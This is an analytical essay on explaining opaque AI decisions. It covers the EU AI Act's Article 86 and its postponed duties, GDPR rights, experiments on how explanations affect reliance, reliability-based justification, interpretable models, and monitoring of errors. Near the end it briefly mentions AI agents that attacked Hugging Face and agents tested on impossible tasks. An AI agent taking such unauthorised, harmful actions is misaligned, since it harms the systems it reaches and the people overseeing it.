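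Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions that affect them. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Wendehorst and Dorffner call this the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected people.

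Article 86 is deliberately broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because the decision need not be fully automated. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that it covers any use of a system that is likely to influence the outcome substantially. A loan officer who refuses a loan after seeing a red warning on the screen could owe the applicant an explanation. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the applicant the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR.

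The Act also exempts systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they only carry out a narrow procedural task. Kowalski notes that developers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, a system exempt for this reason is probably outside Article 86 too. But if the system counts as high-risk, the bank cannot avoid explaining a refusal by claiming that it used the system only for a minor task.

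### Which duties apply now

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of them. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists a further deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

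Articles 13 and 14 are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the part of the Act that was postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the general starting date remains 2 August 2026 and Chapter IX is not among the exceptions, so on this wording Article 86 already applies.

A bank could still object that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III names credit scoring, and that legislators could have added Article 86 to the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it. Her reply fits the wording better, but the bank's objection has some basis because the two articles are meant to work together. Someone refused credit automatically would be safer relying on the GDPR,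 which already applies in full.

The Omnibus also relaxed a duty that affects how well staff can use explanations. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. Future of Privacy Forum explains that they must now help staff develop this understanding but need not guarantee any particular level of it. A loan officer may therefore be allowed to overrule a score without having learned to recognise a bad one.

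### What a legal duty can reveal

Each of these provisions can remove only some kinds of opacity:

| Provision | What it requires | Opacity it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of an automated decision for the person affected | Shallow, and standard where the company can find the answer by testing |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | None directly |
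| AI Act, Article 13 | Information from the developer for the organisation using the system | Shallow, between the two organisations |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | None directly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Shallow, and standard where the organisation can find the answer by testing |

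CK faced shallow opacity. The agency could have known how it had calculated her score, but it did not tell her. A court can remove this kind of opacity by ordering a company to disclose what it knows, provided someone enforces the order.

Standard opacity is more complicated, because a duty cannot make a bank disclose knowledge it does not have but can make it find out what is easy to discover. Even if nobody at the bank knows which generalisations its neural network has learned, staff can rerun an application with a higher income and use the result to give the applicant a correct counterfactual. A bank that cannot do this may have to stop using the network for such decisions, because the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

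Article 13 doesn't remove deep opacity, because a developer can comply by describing the risks it can foresee, and nobody can write instructions about risks that even the experts cannot foresee. People can use the power to stop a system under Article 14 without such foresight, but this depends on someone noticing that the system is doing something wrong. Explanations are supposed to help them notice.

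### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment on this question, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 US hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In some cases the clinicians also saw a model's estimates. About half of the clinicians were given heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

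In some cases, the researchers deliberately biased the model, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A clinician who looked closely at the heat map could see that the model was relying on parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease.

Without a model, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 73 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps' apparent benefit against the biased model, about 2 points, could have been due to chance, and even if real, it offset only about a fifth of the harm.

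In the wolf and husky experiment, by contrast, LIME's explanations helped most students notice that a classifier relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students to judge the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose individual patients. The clinicians might have found the bias more easily if someone had shown them many elderly patients together and asked what was wrong with the model. A hospital can arrange such a review before it adopts a model, but Article 14 also relies on staff to notice problems while they are working.

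The heat maps were also hard for clinicians to interpret, because they marked the areas of an X-ray that influenced the model but not what it was responding to there, such as signs of old age. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on this kind of explanation to correct a biased model, but it did not test explanations that named the improper factor.

### When an explanation makes people less careful

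A fully understandable model can also make mistakes harder to find. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw a simple linear model with all its weights, while others saw only its predictions. Some of the flats were unusual, and the model made large errors on them.

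People who saw a simple model with only two features became better at predicting its outputs. However, participants who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its large errors than those who saw only its predictions, apparently because they had too much information. A bank might therefore meet a demanding transparency standard and still leave its loan officers less likely to notice an unusual application.

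Explanations can also persuade people to accept advice whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence did not improve people's accuracy further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the advice even when it was wrong.

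Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right in 80 per cent of cases with two possible answers. A loan officer accepts its advice 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Her accuracy is:

0.8 · 0.80 + 0.2 · 0.50 = 0.74

Now an explanation makes her 5 points more likely to accept any advice, so that she accepts 85 per cent of right answers and 55 per cent of wrong ones:

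0.8 · 0.85 + 0.2 · 0.45 = 0.77

With the explanations, she makes more correct decisions overall but catches 45 per cent of the model's errors instead of 50, which makes things worse for applicants whom the model has wrongly scored. A bank that measured only her total accuracy would miss this and conclude that the explanations had worked.

Written explanations from language models seem to have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation could therefore make a wrong loan recommendation more convincing,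 unless it contained something the officer could check or a contradiction she could notice.

### When checking becomes easier

Other experiments have found explanations that do reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefits. People may follow an AI without thinking because checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. If so, an explanation should help only when it makes checking noticeably easier.

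In five studies with 731 participants, many had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In an easy maze, people could check the suggested exit without an explanation. In a hard one, an explanation that highlighted the route made it much easier to see whether it ran through a wall, and people followed wrong suggestions less often. Explanations that took a lot of effort to check did not have this advantage. People were also more willing to check when the reward for a correct answer was higher.

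A person who can see the whole route through the maze can be sure whether it works. A loan officer who sees a feature score of 0.5 for low income can confirm that the income is low, but not that the applicant will default. Most loan decisions, and many diagnoses, are more like this than like the maze.

The facts about an applicant in a loan explanation are often easy to check, and the applicant is the best person to check them. If the bank tells her that a default two years ago counted against her, she knows whether she defaulted. The credit agency may have confused her with someone of the same name, which a loan officer who sees only the file would have no reason to suspect. Explanations are therefore likely to be better at revealing wrong data than wrong generalisations, because an applicant can show that a default was not hers much more easily than she can show that the model gives defaults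 too much weight.

How people receive an explanation also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping its flavour. Some saw an AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but did not eliminate it. They most helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

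A bank could do the same, without changing the explanation, by having its officers record their own judgment before they see the score. This would take more time, so a bank that bought the system to save time might not accept it.

### Feeling informed

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chose its explanations through customer surveys would probably reject these designs.

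Loredan cites several studies as showing that XAI increases users' trust in automated decisions, and presents this as a benefit. Trust may save an applicant from a pointless appeal if the bank has treated her correctly, but if the bank has made a mistake, trust may stop her from contesting it. More trust is useful only if it is mainly trust in correct decisions, which a survey of trust alone cannot show.

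For the same reason, a test of explanations has to include wrong decisions and measure how often people notice them. It also needs a comparison group that receives the same decisions without explanations. If that group had no model at all, any improvement could come from the model's advice rather than the explanations.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to this comparison. The average combines very different tasks and explanations, so it is compatible with the benefit in the maze studies, but it does not support the idea that explanations generally make people effective at checking a model.

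### Critical engagement

A 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* defends explanations, arguing that they let clinicians engage critically with a model's advice. For example, a doctor might learn that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk score, as in the system Zerilli discusses. She can then reject the advice for a reason she can explain to colleagues. If she sees just "low risk", she can only follow the advice or ignore it.

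This argument, like Baum and colleagues' argument about responsibility, concerns whether people can answer for the decisions they make with a model's help. It does not require explanations to make clinicians more accurate on average. An officer who never overrules the model may still be better able to defend her decisions if she has considered the reasons for its outputs.

But people who have an opportunity to think critically may not take it. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had the medical knowledge to question the biased model, yet most of the harm remained. One could reply that the heat maps gave them little to disagree with, because a red patch near the collarbone is not a claim that a doctor can dispute, as "the patient's age strongly favours pneumonia" would be. This reply is reasonable, but testing it would require an experiment that compares the two kinds of explanation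 on the same biased model.

Critical engagement can also lead a doctor to reject good advice because the model relies on a factor she does not recognise, even though that factor does predict the disease. Requiring every recommendation to make sense to her would prevent some errors and cause others. How often each happens depends on how good the model is, how much she knows and how much time she has. The argument for critical engagement is therefore strongest for experienced staff, familiar factors and decisions that are not urgent, and weakest for a clerk who has to approve several hundred scores a day.

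### Overturned decisions

Court cases show that people can obtain explanations, but often only with great effort. By the time the CJEU ruled, CK had waited more than five years since the Austrian decision in her favour. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the case, notes that the CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, so the Austrian court still had to apply the ruling. The CJEU established CK's right to understand the refusal, but did not rule that the refusal was wrong or give her the contract.

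Uber drivers won a similar right in 2023, when a Dutch appeal court ordered the company to explain automated decisions that had led it to deactivate their accounts. The court considered the human involvement in these decisions little more than symbolic. Here, too, the drivers mainly won access to information. An explanation may later help a driver show that an accusation of fraud was false, but the right to receive one does not prove this.

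A case from Idaho comes closer to showing that disclosure can overturn decisions. Adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula the state used to set their care budgets. The state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. After the plaintiffs obtained it through the court, experts found serious problems with its data and statistics, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled the method unconstitutional.

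The Idaho formula was opaque, but it was not a neural network and could be explained without a post-hoc method. The plaintiffs also had lawyers, experts and a group of people affected by the same rule, so they could challenge the method and not just one budget. A single applicant with a one-paragraph explanation from her bank has none of these advantages.

Such cases do not reveal how often explanations correct mistakes, because people who get no useful explanation, or give up, rarely appear in court records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank wrongly refuses 500 people in a year. If 10 per cent of them ask for an explanation, 40 per cent of those recognise the error and half of those win an appeal, the share of errors corrected is:

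0.10 · 0.40 · 0.50 = 0.02

Only 10 of the 500 get their loans. If better explanations let everyone who requested one recognise the error, the number would rise to 25. If the explanations stayed the same but the bank sent one to every rejected applicant, the number could rise to 100. The estimate of 100 optimistically assumes that people who had not planned to request an explanation would read it as carefully as those who had.

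To estimate how much explanations help, researchers would need to give them to some rejected applicants and give others only the result, then compare how many wrong decisions each group got reversed. They would also need an independent way to identify the wrong decisions, since a successful appeal may depend as much on the applicant's persistence as on the merits of the case.

Groups may be able to detect errors that individuals miss. A&O Shearman report that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act. An organisation that gathered explanations from a thousand rejected applicants could check whether postcode or another factor keeps recurring, a pattern no single applicant could see. To test whether refusals vary by ethnicity, it would also need data on applicants' ethnicity. The Omnibus allows companies to process such sensitive data, under strict conditions,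 to find and correct bias, but Future of Privacy Forum note that the new provision does not oblige companies to look for bias.

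## Can a decision be justified without an explanation?

An explanation helps an applicant only if she asks for it, spots the error and persists with an appeal. A bank might therefore try to justify its refusals in some other way. It could show that its model is nearly always right, or that using the model does more good than harm. It could also switch to a simpler model, or use the existing one for a task where nobody has to explain its outputs.

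### Trusting a reliable process

People already trust many things they cannot explain. Babic and colleagues point out that paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how. Patients trust such drugs because of clinical trials and because they trust the agencies and doctors who vouch for them.

Durán and Formanek developed a theory of when scientists may believe a computer simulation. They accept that no scientist could check every step of most simulations, but they deny that she has to. According to *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their version, *computational reliabilism*, looks for evidence of reliability outside the calculation, because nobody can survey the calculation itself. This evidence has four sources:

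- verification and validation, which test whether the program calculates correctly and whether its results match the real system
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts in the field

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes how Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied the theory to medical AI. On their view, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable. They say the theory deals with opacity in an unusual way, since it "makes no attempts to solve it". A good test result is not enough to make a system reliable, though. A system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on its test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that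 face shape does not indicate criminality.

Alex London (2019) reached a similar conclusion about medicine, according to Buijsman. Doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He warns that if hospitals prefer explainable systems to more accurate ones, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. The history of medicine gives this argument some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Surgeons long removed as much of the breast as they could from cancer patients, on the plausible theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

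Krishnan (2020) considers three reasons for demanding explanations. The first is that decision-makers need a justification for relying on a system, and she answers that its reliability provides one. The second is that explanations might reveal discrimination. Krishnan replies that a bank can find discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, and can reduce it with existing techniques that do not require understanding the model. The third is that someone who disagrees with a system has to reconcile its judgment with her own. Krishnan thinks knowing which features the system considered is enough for this. Buijsman, who also sets out Krishnan's arguments, doubts it, because seeing feature scores in experiments improved people's decisions little or not at all.

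### What 3,000 successes prove

Suppose the bank tries its model on n independent applications and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is 0.1 per cent for 3,000 trials. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of tests of this length. The bank can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The bank would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

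The trials also have to be independent. If the bank's staff wrote 30 test cases and tried 100 slightly different versions of each, they might learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the limit would be closer to 10 per cent.

Finally, future cases must resemble the tested ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model fails on a fifth of applicants who have just lost a job in one industry, and on nobody else. If these applicants make up one in 10,000 past applicants, the model has a 94 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a recession then raises their share to 5 per cent, the model will fail on 1 per cent of all applicants, ten times the limit that the test seemed to support.

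Müller's argument casts doubt on this last condition if it is extended to behaviour. If experts cannot know how a system will behave in new situations, they cannot know whether its track record applies there. Methods for forecasting rare failures rely on the same condition. Deep opacity therefore weakens justifications based on reliability as well as those based on explanations.

A defender of computational reliabilism can reply that a track record is only one of the four sources of evidence for reliability. For example, an economist might warn the bank of a recession, and the bank's staff could then test the model on a sample with many more unemployed applicants. This is a good reply for a loan model, because the model has only a few dozen inputs and people know roughly how the economy can change. It is less convincing for OpenAI's agents, because someone would have had to think of testing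 hundreds of them together on impossible tasks.

### Reliable at what?

A system can be reliable at the wrong task. In the pneumonia case that Zerilli discusses, Caruana and colleagues' neural network estimated patients' risk of death more accurately than the alternatives. More tests on old patient records would have confirmed its low risk scores for asthmatics, but those results would no longer have applied once a hospital acted on the scores. Caruana and colleagues preferred less accurate models in which they could see and change the weight for asthma.

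Experts therefore sometimes need an explanation to judge whether a system is reliable. They can reject the criminality score without one, because anyone can see that its input is a face. But if the bank's model uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity, they cannot object until someone discovers this.

Fairness may also require more than reliability. Buijsman compares the reliability view with what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and releases the innocent often enough. But many people think defendants should have a chance to speak and present evidence even when the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. An applicant whom an accurate model wrongly rejects has a similar complaint, and she may be rejected again at every bank that uses the same model.

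### Justifying the use of a system

Babic and colleagues would judge a model by whether people can justify using it. They favour calling a model *justifiable* if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They conclude that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can readily understand it.

Researchers at Stanford University built a neural network to predict which patients will die in the next 3 to 12 months. Babic and colleagues ask whether a hospital should give patients such a prediction at all, because it could disrupt the rest of their lives. An explanation of how the network made the prediction would not answer this question.

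In Babic and colleagues' other main example, an algorithm gives a patient called Tom a low place in the queue for a kidney. To judge whether this is acceptable, they would compare how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would probably bring. They might also insist that race and religion must not count, whatever the consequences.

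Now suppose the queue consists of 50 young black patients in good general health and 50 older white patients in poor health, and the algorithm has put all the white patients first. Tom, who is black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, and Tom can object to it without knowing anything about how the algorithm works.

They compare this kind of review to an appeal court, which examines the reasons a trial judge gave rather than what led her to the decision. In a footnote they make an exception for evidence that the judge took a bribe, but this exception may cover more than they suggest. Suppose an applicant's surname decided the loan model's output, and the bank defends the refusal by citing her debts. Even if the refusal was right, the bank has denied her a fair hearing, like a court that upholds a bribed judge's verdict because the evidence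 would have supported it.

People can detect some faults from outcomes alone. Suppose a hospital gives scarce flu treatment to the sickest patients, and later finds that it refused black patients four times as often as white patients. Babic and colleagues say the rule might still be sound if the white patients really were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure of sickness often missed illness in black patients. To find out which is true, the hospital has to investigate causes, but it can do so by studying the measure and what later happened to the patients, without knowing how a network computes its outputs.

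The bank might also train a second model to write a justification for each decision. This could help staff notice mistakes, because a bad decision is hard to defend without a false statement or a gap in the argument. But Kim and colleagues found that explanations also lead people to rely more on wrong answers. Justifications that each seem reasonable could also add up to unfair treatment. For example, the bank might refuse some applicants because their debts exceed 35 per cent of their income, while allowing 45 per cent for people from a richer district. Either limit is defensible, so only someone who compared many decisions would notice the difference. Babic and colleagues would leave justification to people, because the facts in a model's training data cannot determine which ethical principles to adopt.

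### Weighing harms that nobody can list

To weigh *expected* benefits and harms, people need some idea of what could happen and how likely it is. An organ-allocation algorithm can only rank patients, so doctors can work out what each ranking would mean for those patients. Nobody could list the possible outcomes in this way for an assistant that answers letters and makes payments.

The bank can still allow for harms it cannot list if it can limit their size. Let B be the average benefit of using the system once, after subtracting the known harms. Let q be the chance of an unforeseen failure and H the most harm that one failure could do. Whatever those failures turn out to be, the system does more good than harm on average if:

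B > q · H

Suppose B is 20 euros per application and the 3,000 trials support a q of at most 0.1 per cent. If the worst possible failure is a lending mistake that costs 5,000 euros (H), unforeseen failures cost at most 5 euros per application on average, and the bank can justify using the system. If the system can also move money out of customers' accounts, H might be 5 million euros, and unforeseen failures could cost up to 5,000 euros per application on average.

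Deep opacity makes any estimate of q doubtful, because the trials may not resemble future cases. The first system has some margin for error, since q could be almost four times as high before the expected harm exceeded the benefit. For the second, q would have to be below one in 250,000. The bank would need about 750,000 successful trials to support that, so it would be easier to stop the system from making payments.

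An average gain is also not enough if a few customers bear all the harm, so Babic and colleagues ask how benefits and harms are distributed instead of simply adding them up.

### Simpler models

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A loan refusal needs one, so he thinks banks should not use opaque machine learning to decide on loans, though they could use ordinary software that follows rules people have written. The "catch" in his title concerns explainable machine learning. Robbins argues that its explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that these people can write the rules themselves.

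Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give them. For example, a law school might agree to consider only university grades and admission test scores, but not know which combination of the two identifies the most talented students. A linear model could learn the two weights from past records, and anyone could read them, so the reply applies to interpretable models as well as opaque ones.

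Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate, but Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear tendency for them to be, so a bank should not assume that using one means giving up accuracy. These studies do not show that a simple model can always match a complex one. Babic and colleagues, who favour interpretable models where developers can build them, say that a simple model that does so can be very hard to find and may not exist. Such a model is more likely when a few measurements contain most of the useful information.

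A loan form with a few dozen entries is a promising case for an interpretable model. The bank could train a simple model and an opaque one, then compare them on applications not used to train either. If the simple model did as well, the bank would have little reason to keep the opaque one. Interpretable models are much harder to build for photographs and free text, and no list of readable rules could replace a general-purpose chatbot.

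*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a "Glassbox Framework" to make generative models, which produce text or images, easier to inspect. The framework places a Bayesian network between the user's request and the model's output. This network is a diagram of factors linked by stated probabilities, so experts can examine and correct it before anyone uses the system. The paper presents the framework as a conceptual architecture and acknowledges a gap between language and probability. If a language model translated an applicant's letter into the network's factors, its mistakes would be as hard to explain as any of its other outputs.

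An interpretable model helps the bank explain a refusal and find improper factors, but it does not predict recessions. It may not help loan officers much either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a simple model's weights were worse at correcting its large errors.

### When accurate advice does not help

Buijsman has a different objection to the reliability view. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so a model's accuracy does not determine how accurate the decisions are. People have to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and they often do neither well.

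Buijsman reports an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the output of an AI system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their answer. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a control group without AI. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their own answer in 72 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

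This cannot be the whole explanation. If people who started at 55.5 per cent had switched in 28 per cent of disagreements, regardless of who was right, their accuracy should have risen by:

0.28 · (0.86 − 0.555) ≈ 0.085

That would have brought them to about 64 per cent. Either they rejected the advice mainly when it was right, or the advice on the reviews they saw was less accurate than 86 per cent. Until we know which, the experiment is weak evidence that people waste accurate advice.

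Telling people a system's accuracy also seems to have little effect. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95 per cent accurate and others that it was 60 per cent accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. A bank could therefore publish an honest track record and find that its officers hardly took it into account.

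An accurate system can also make people careless. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. According to Buijsman, recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time on the task and clicked less. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate system, but worse with the more accurate one.

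Explanations might keep people more alert. Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw only the answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after it began to make more mistakes. A track record cannot reveal this kind of change in advance.

These experiments do not show that accurate advice is generally useless, since people with AI help did better on average than people alone in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Buijsman also concedes that his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that improves the final decisions. But the bank has to measure the decisions its officers make with the model, because the model's accuracy does not show how good those decisions are.

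### Jobs that leave the explaining to people

Buijsman concludes that organisations should avoid systems whose output is more or less the final decision, such as "refuse this loan". They should look for roles in which people can explain the decision without mentioning the AI. He gives three examples from medicine and insurance:

| Setting | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and further tests | Make the diagnosis from the test results |
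| Breast cancer screening | Reads each scan independently, in place of a second radiologist | One radiologist reads each scan, and either reader can send the patient for further tests |
| Health insurance | Approves claims that score above a threshold | Decide all other claims without any AI advice |

In the insurance example, the AI never rejects a claim. Each rejection comes from an employee who has examined the claim and can give reasons for rejecting it. The company justifies the automatic approvals by the system's reliability, and checks a sample of them. A bank could organise its lending the same way, with a model approving the clearest applications and officers deciding the rest without seeing the model's score.

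This would give every rejected applicant a human reason, but the model would still influence who gets refused. Suppose two districts have equally good applicants, but the model sends the officers 20 per cent of applicants from the first and 40 per cent from the second. If the officers refuse 40 per cent of the files they see, they refuse 8 per cent of all applicants from the first district and 16 per cent from the second. Each refusal may have a sound explanation, yet the model has made applicants from the second district twice as likely to be refused, and none of the explanations mentions the model. The bank could detect this only by comparing the districts.

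The officers might also guess that any file on their desk has failed the model's test, and judge it more harshly. The bank could prevent this by also sending them a random selection of the clearest applications. Automatic approval is also less safe in lending than in insurance, because approving a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it.

In the sepsis example, a doctor can explain her diagnosis by citing the tests she ran, but she may not notice that the system failed to suggest an important test. Buijsman's proposal therefore works best when people can still do the whole task themselves. He recognises this and assumes that clinicians keep their skill at deciding which tests a patient needs.

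### Limits, monitoring and reversal

Some opacity will remain whatever job an organisation gives the system. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) proposes that organisations first reduce the opacity they can avoid, then set bounds on the rest, and finally base trust on institutional oversight. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, also want organisations to govern opacity rather than assume that more disclosure would remove it. "Apophatic" comes from a theological tradition that describes God only by what one cannot say about him. Here it means stating clearly what nobody can claim to know about a system. Explanations to users must stay within those limits, and institutions provide monitoring, audits and conditions for refusing to rely on the system.

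This approach would rule out unqualified assurances, such as a hospital's promise that its records will always be anonymous. But an overseer may know no more than the developer about what a system will do, so protection has to come from measures that don't depend on knowing this.

Restricting what a system can do doesn't require a forecast of its behaviour. For example, software can block unsigned refusals without one, just as the noise in a differentially private survey protects respondents without one. Restrictions are harder to enforce on agents that can write programs and use networks, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

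Monitoring can also work without a prediction. Suppose reviewers check a random share a of the bank's decisions and recognise every failure they see. The average number of failures up to and including the first one they catch is:

1 / a

If a bank's reviewers check a random 2 per cent of its model's lending decisions, the model will on average have failed 50 times by the time they catch the first failure. If they check 10 per cent, the average is 10 failures. These averages hold whatever the failure rate is and whatever causes the failures, so the bank needs neither a forecast nor an explanation. It does need reviewers who can recognise a failure. When the bank wrongly refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could learn this by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, though it would lose money on some of them.

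Whether ten or fifty failures are acceptable depends largely on whether anyone can undo them. A bank that finds a fault in its model can reconsider the applications it refused and offer the loans, although an applicant may by then have lost the house she wanted to buy. A hospital cannot take back a transplanted kidney or recall every copy of a published dataset. Where the first failure could do serious and permanent harm, monitoring would catch it too late, so the hospital has to restrict the system or do without it.
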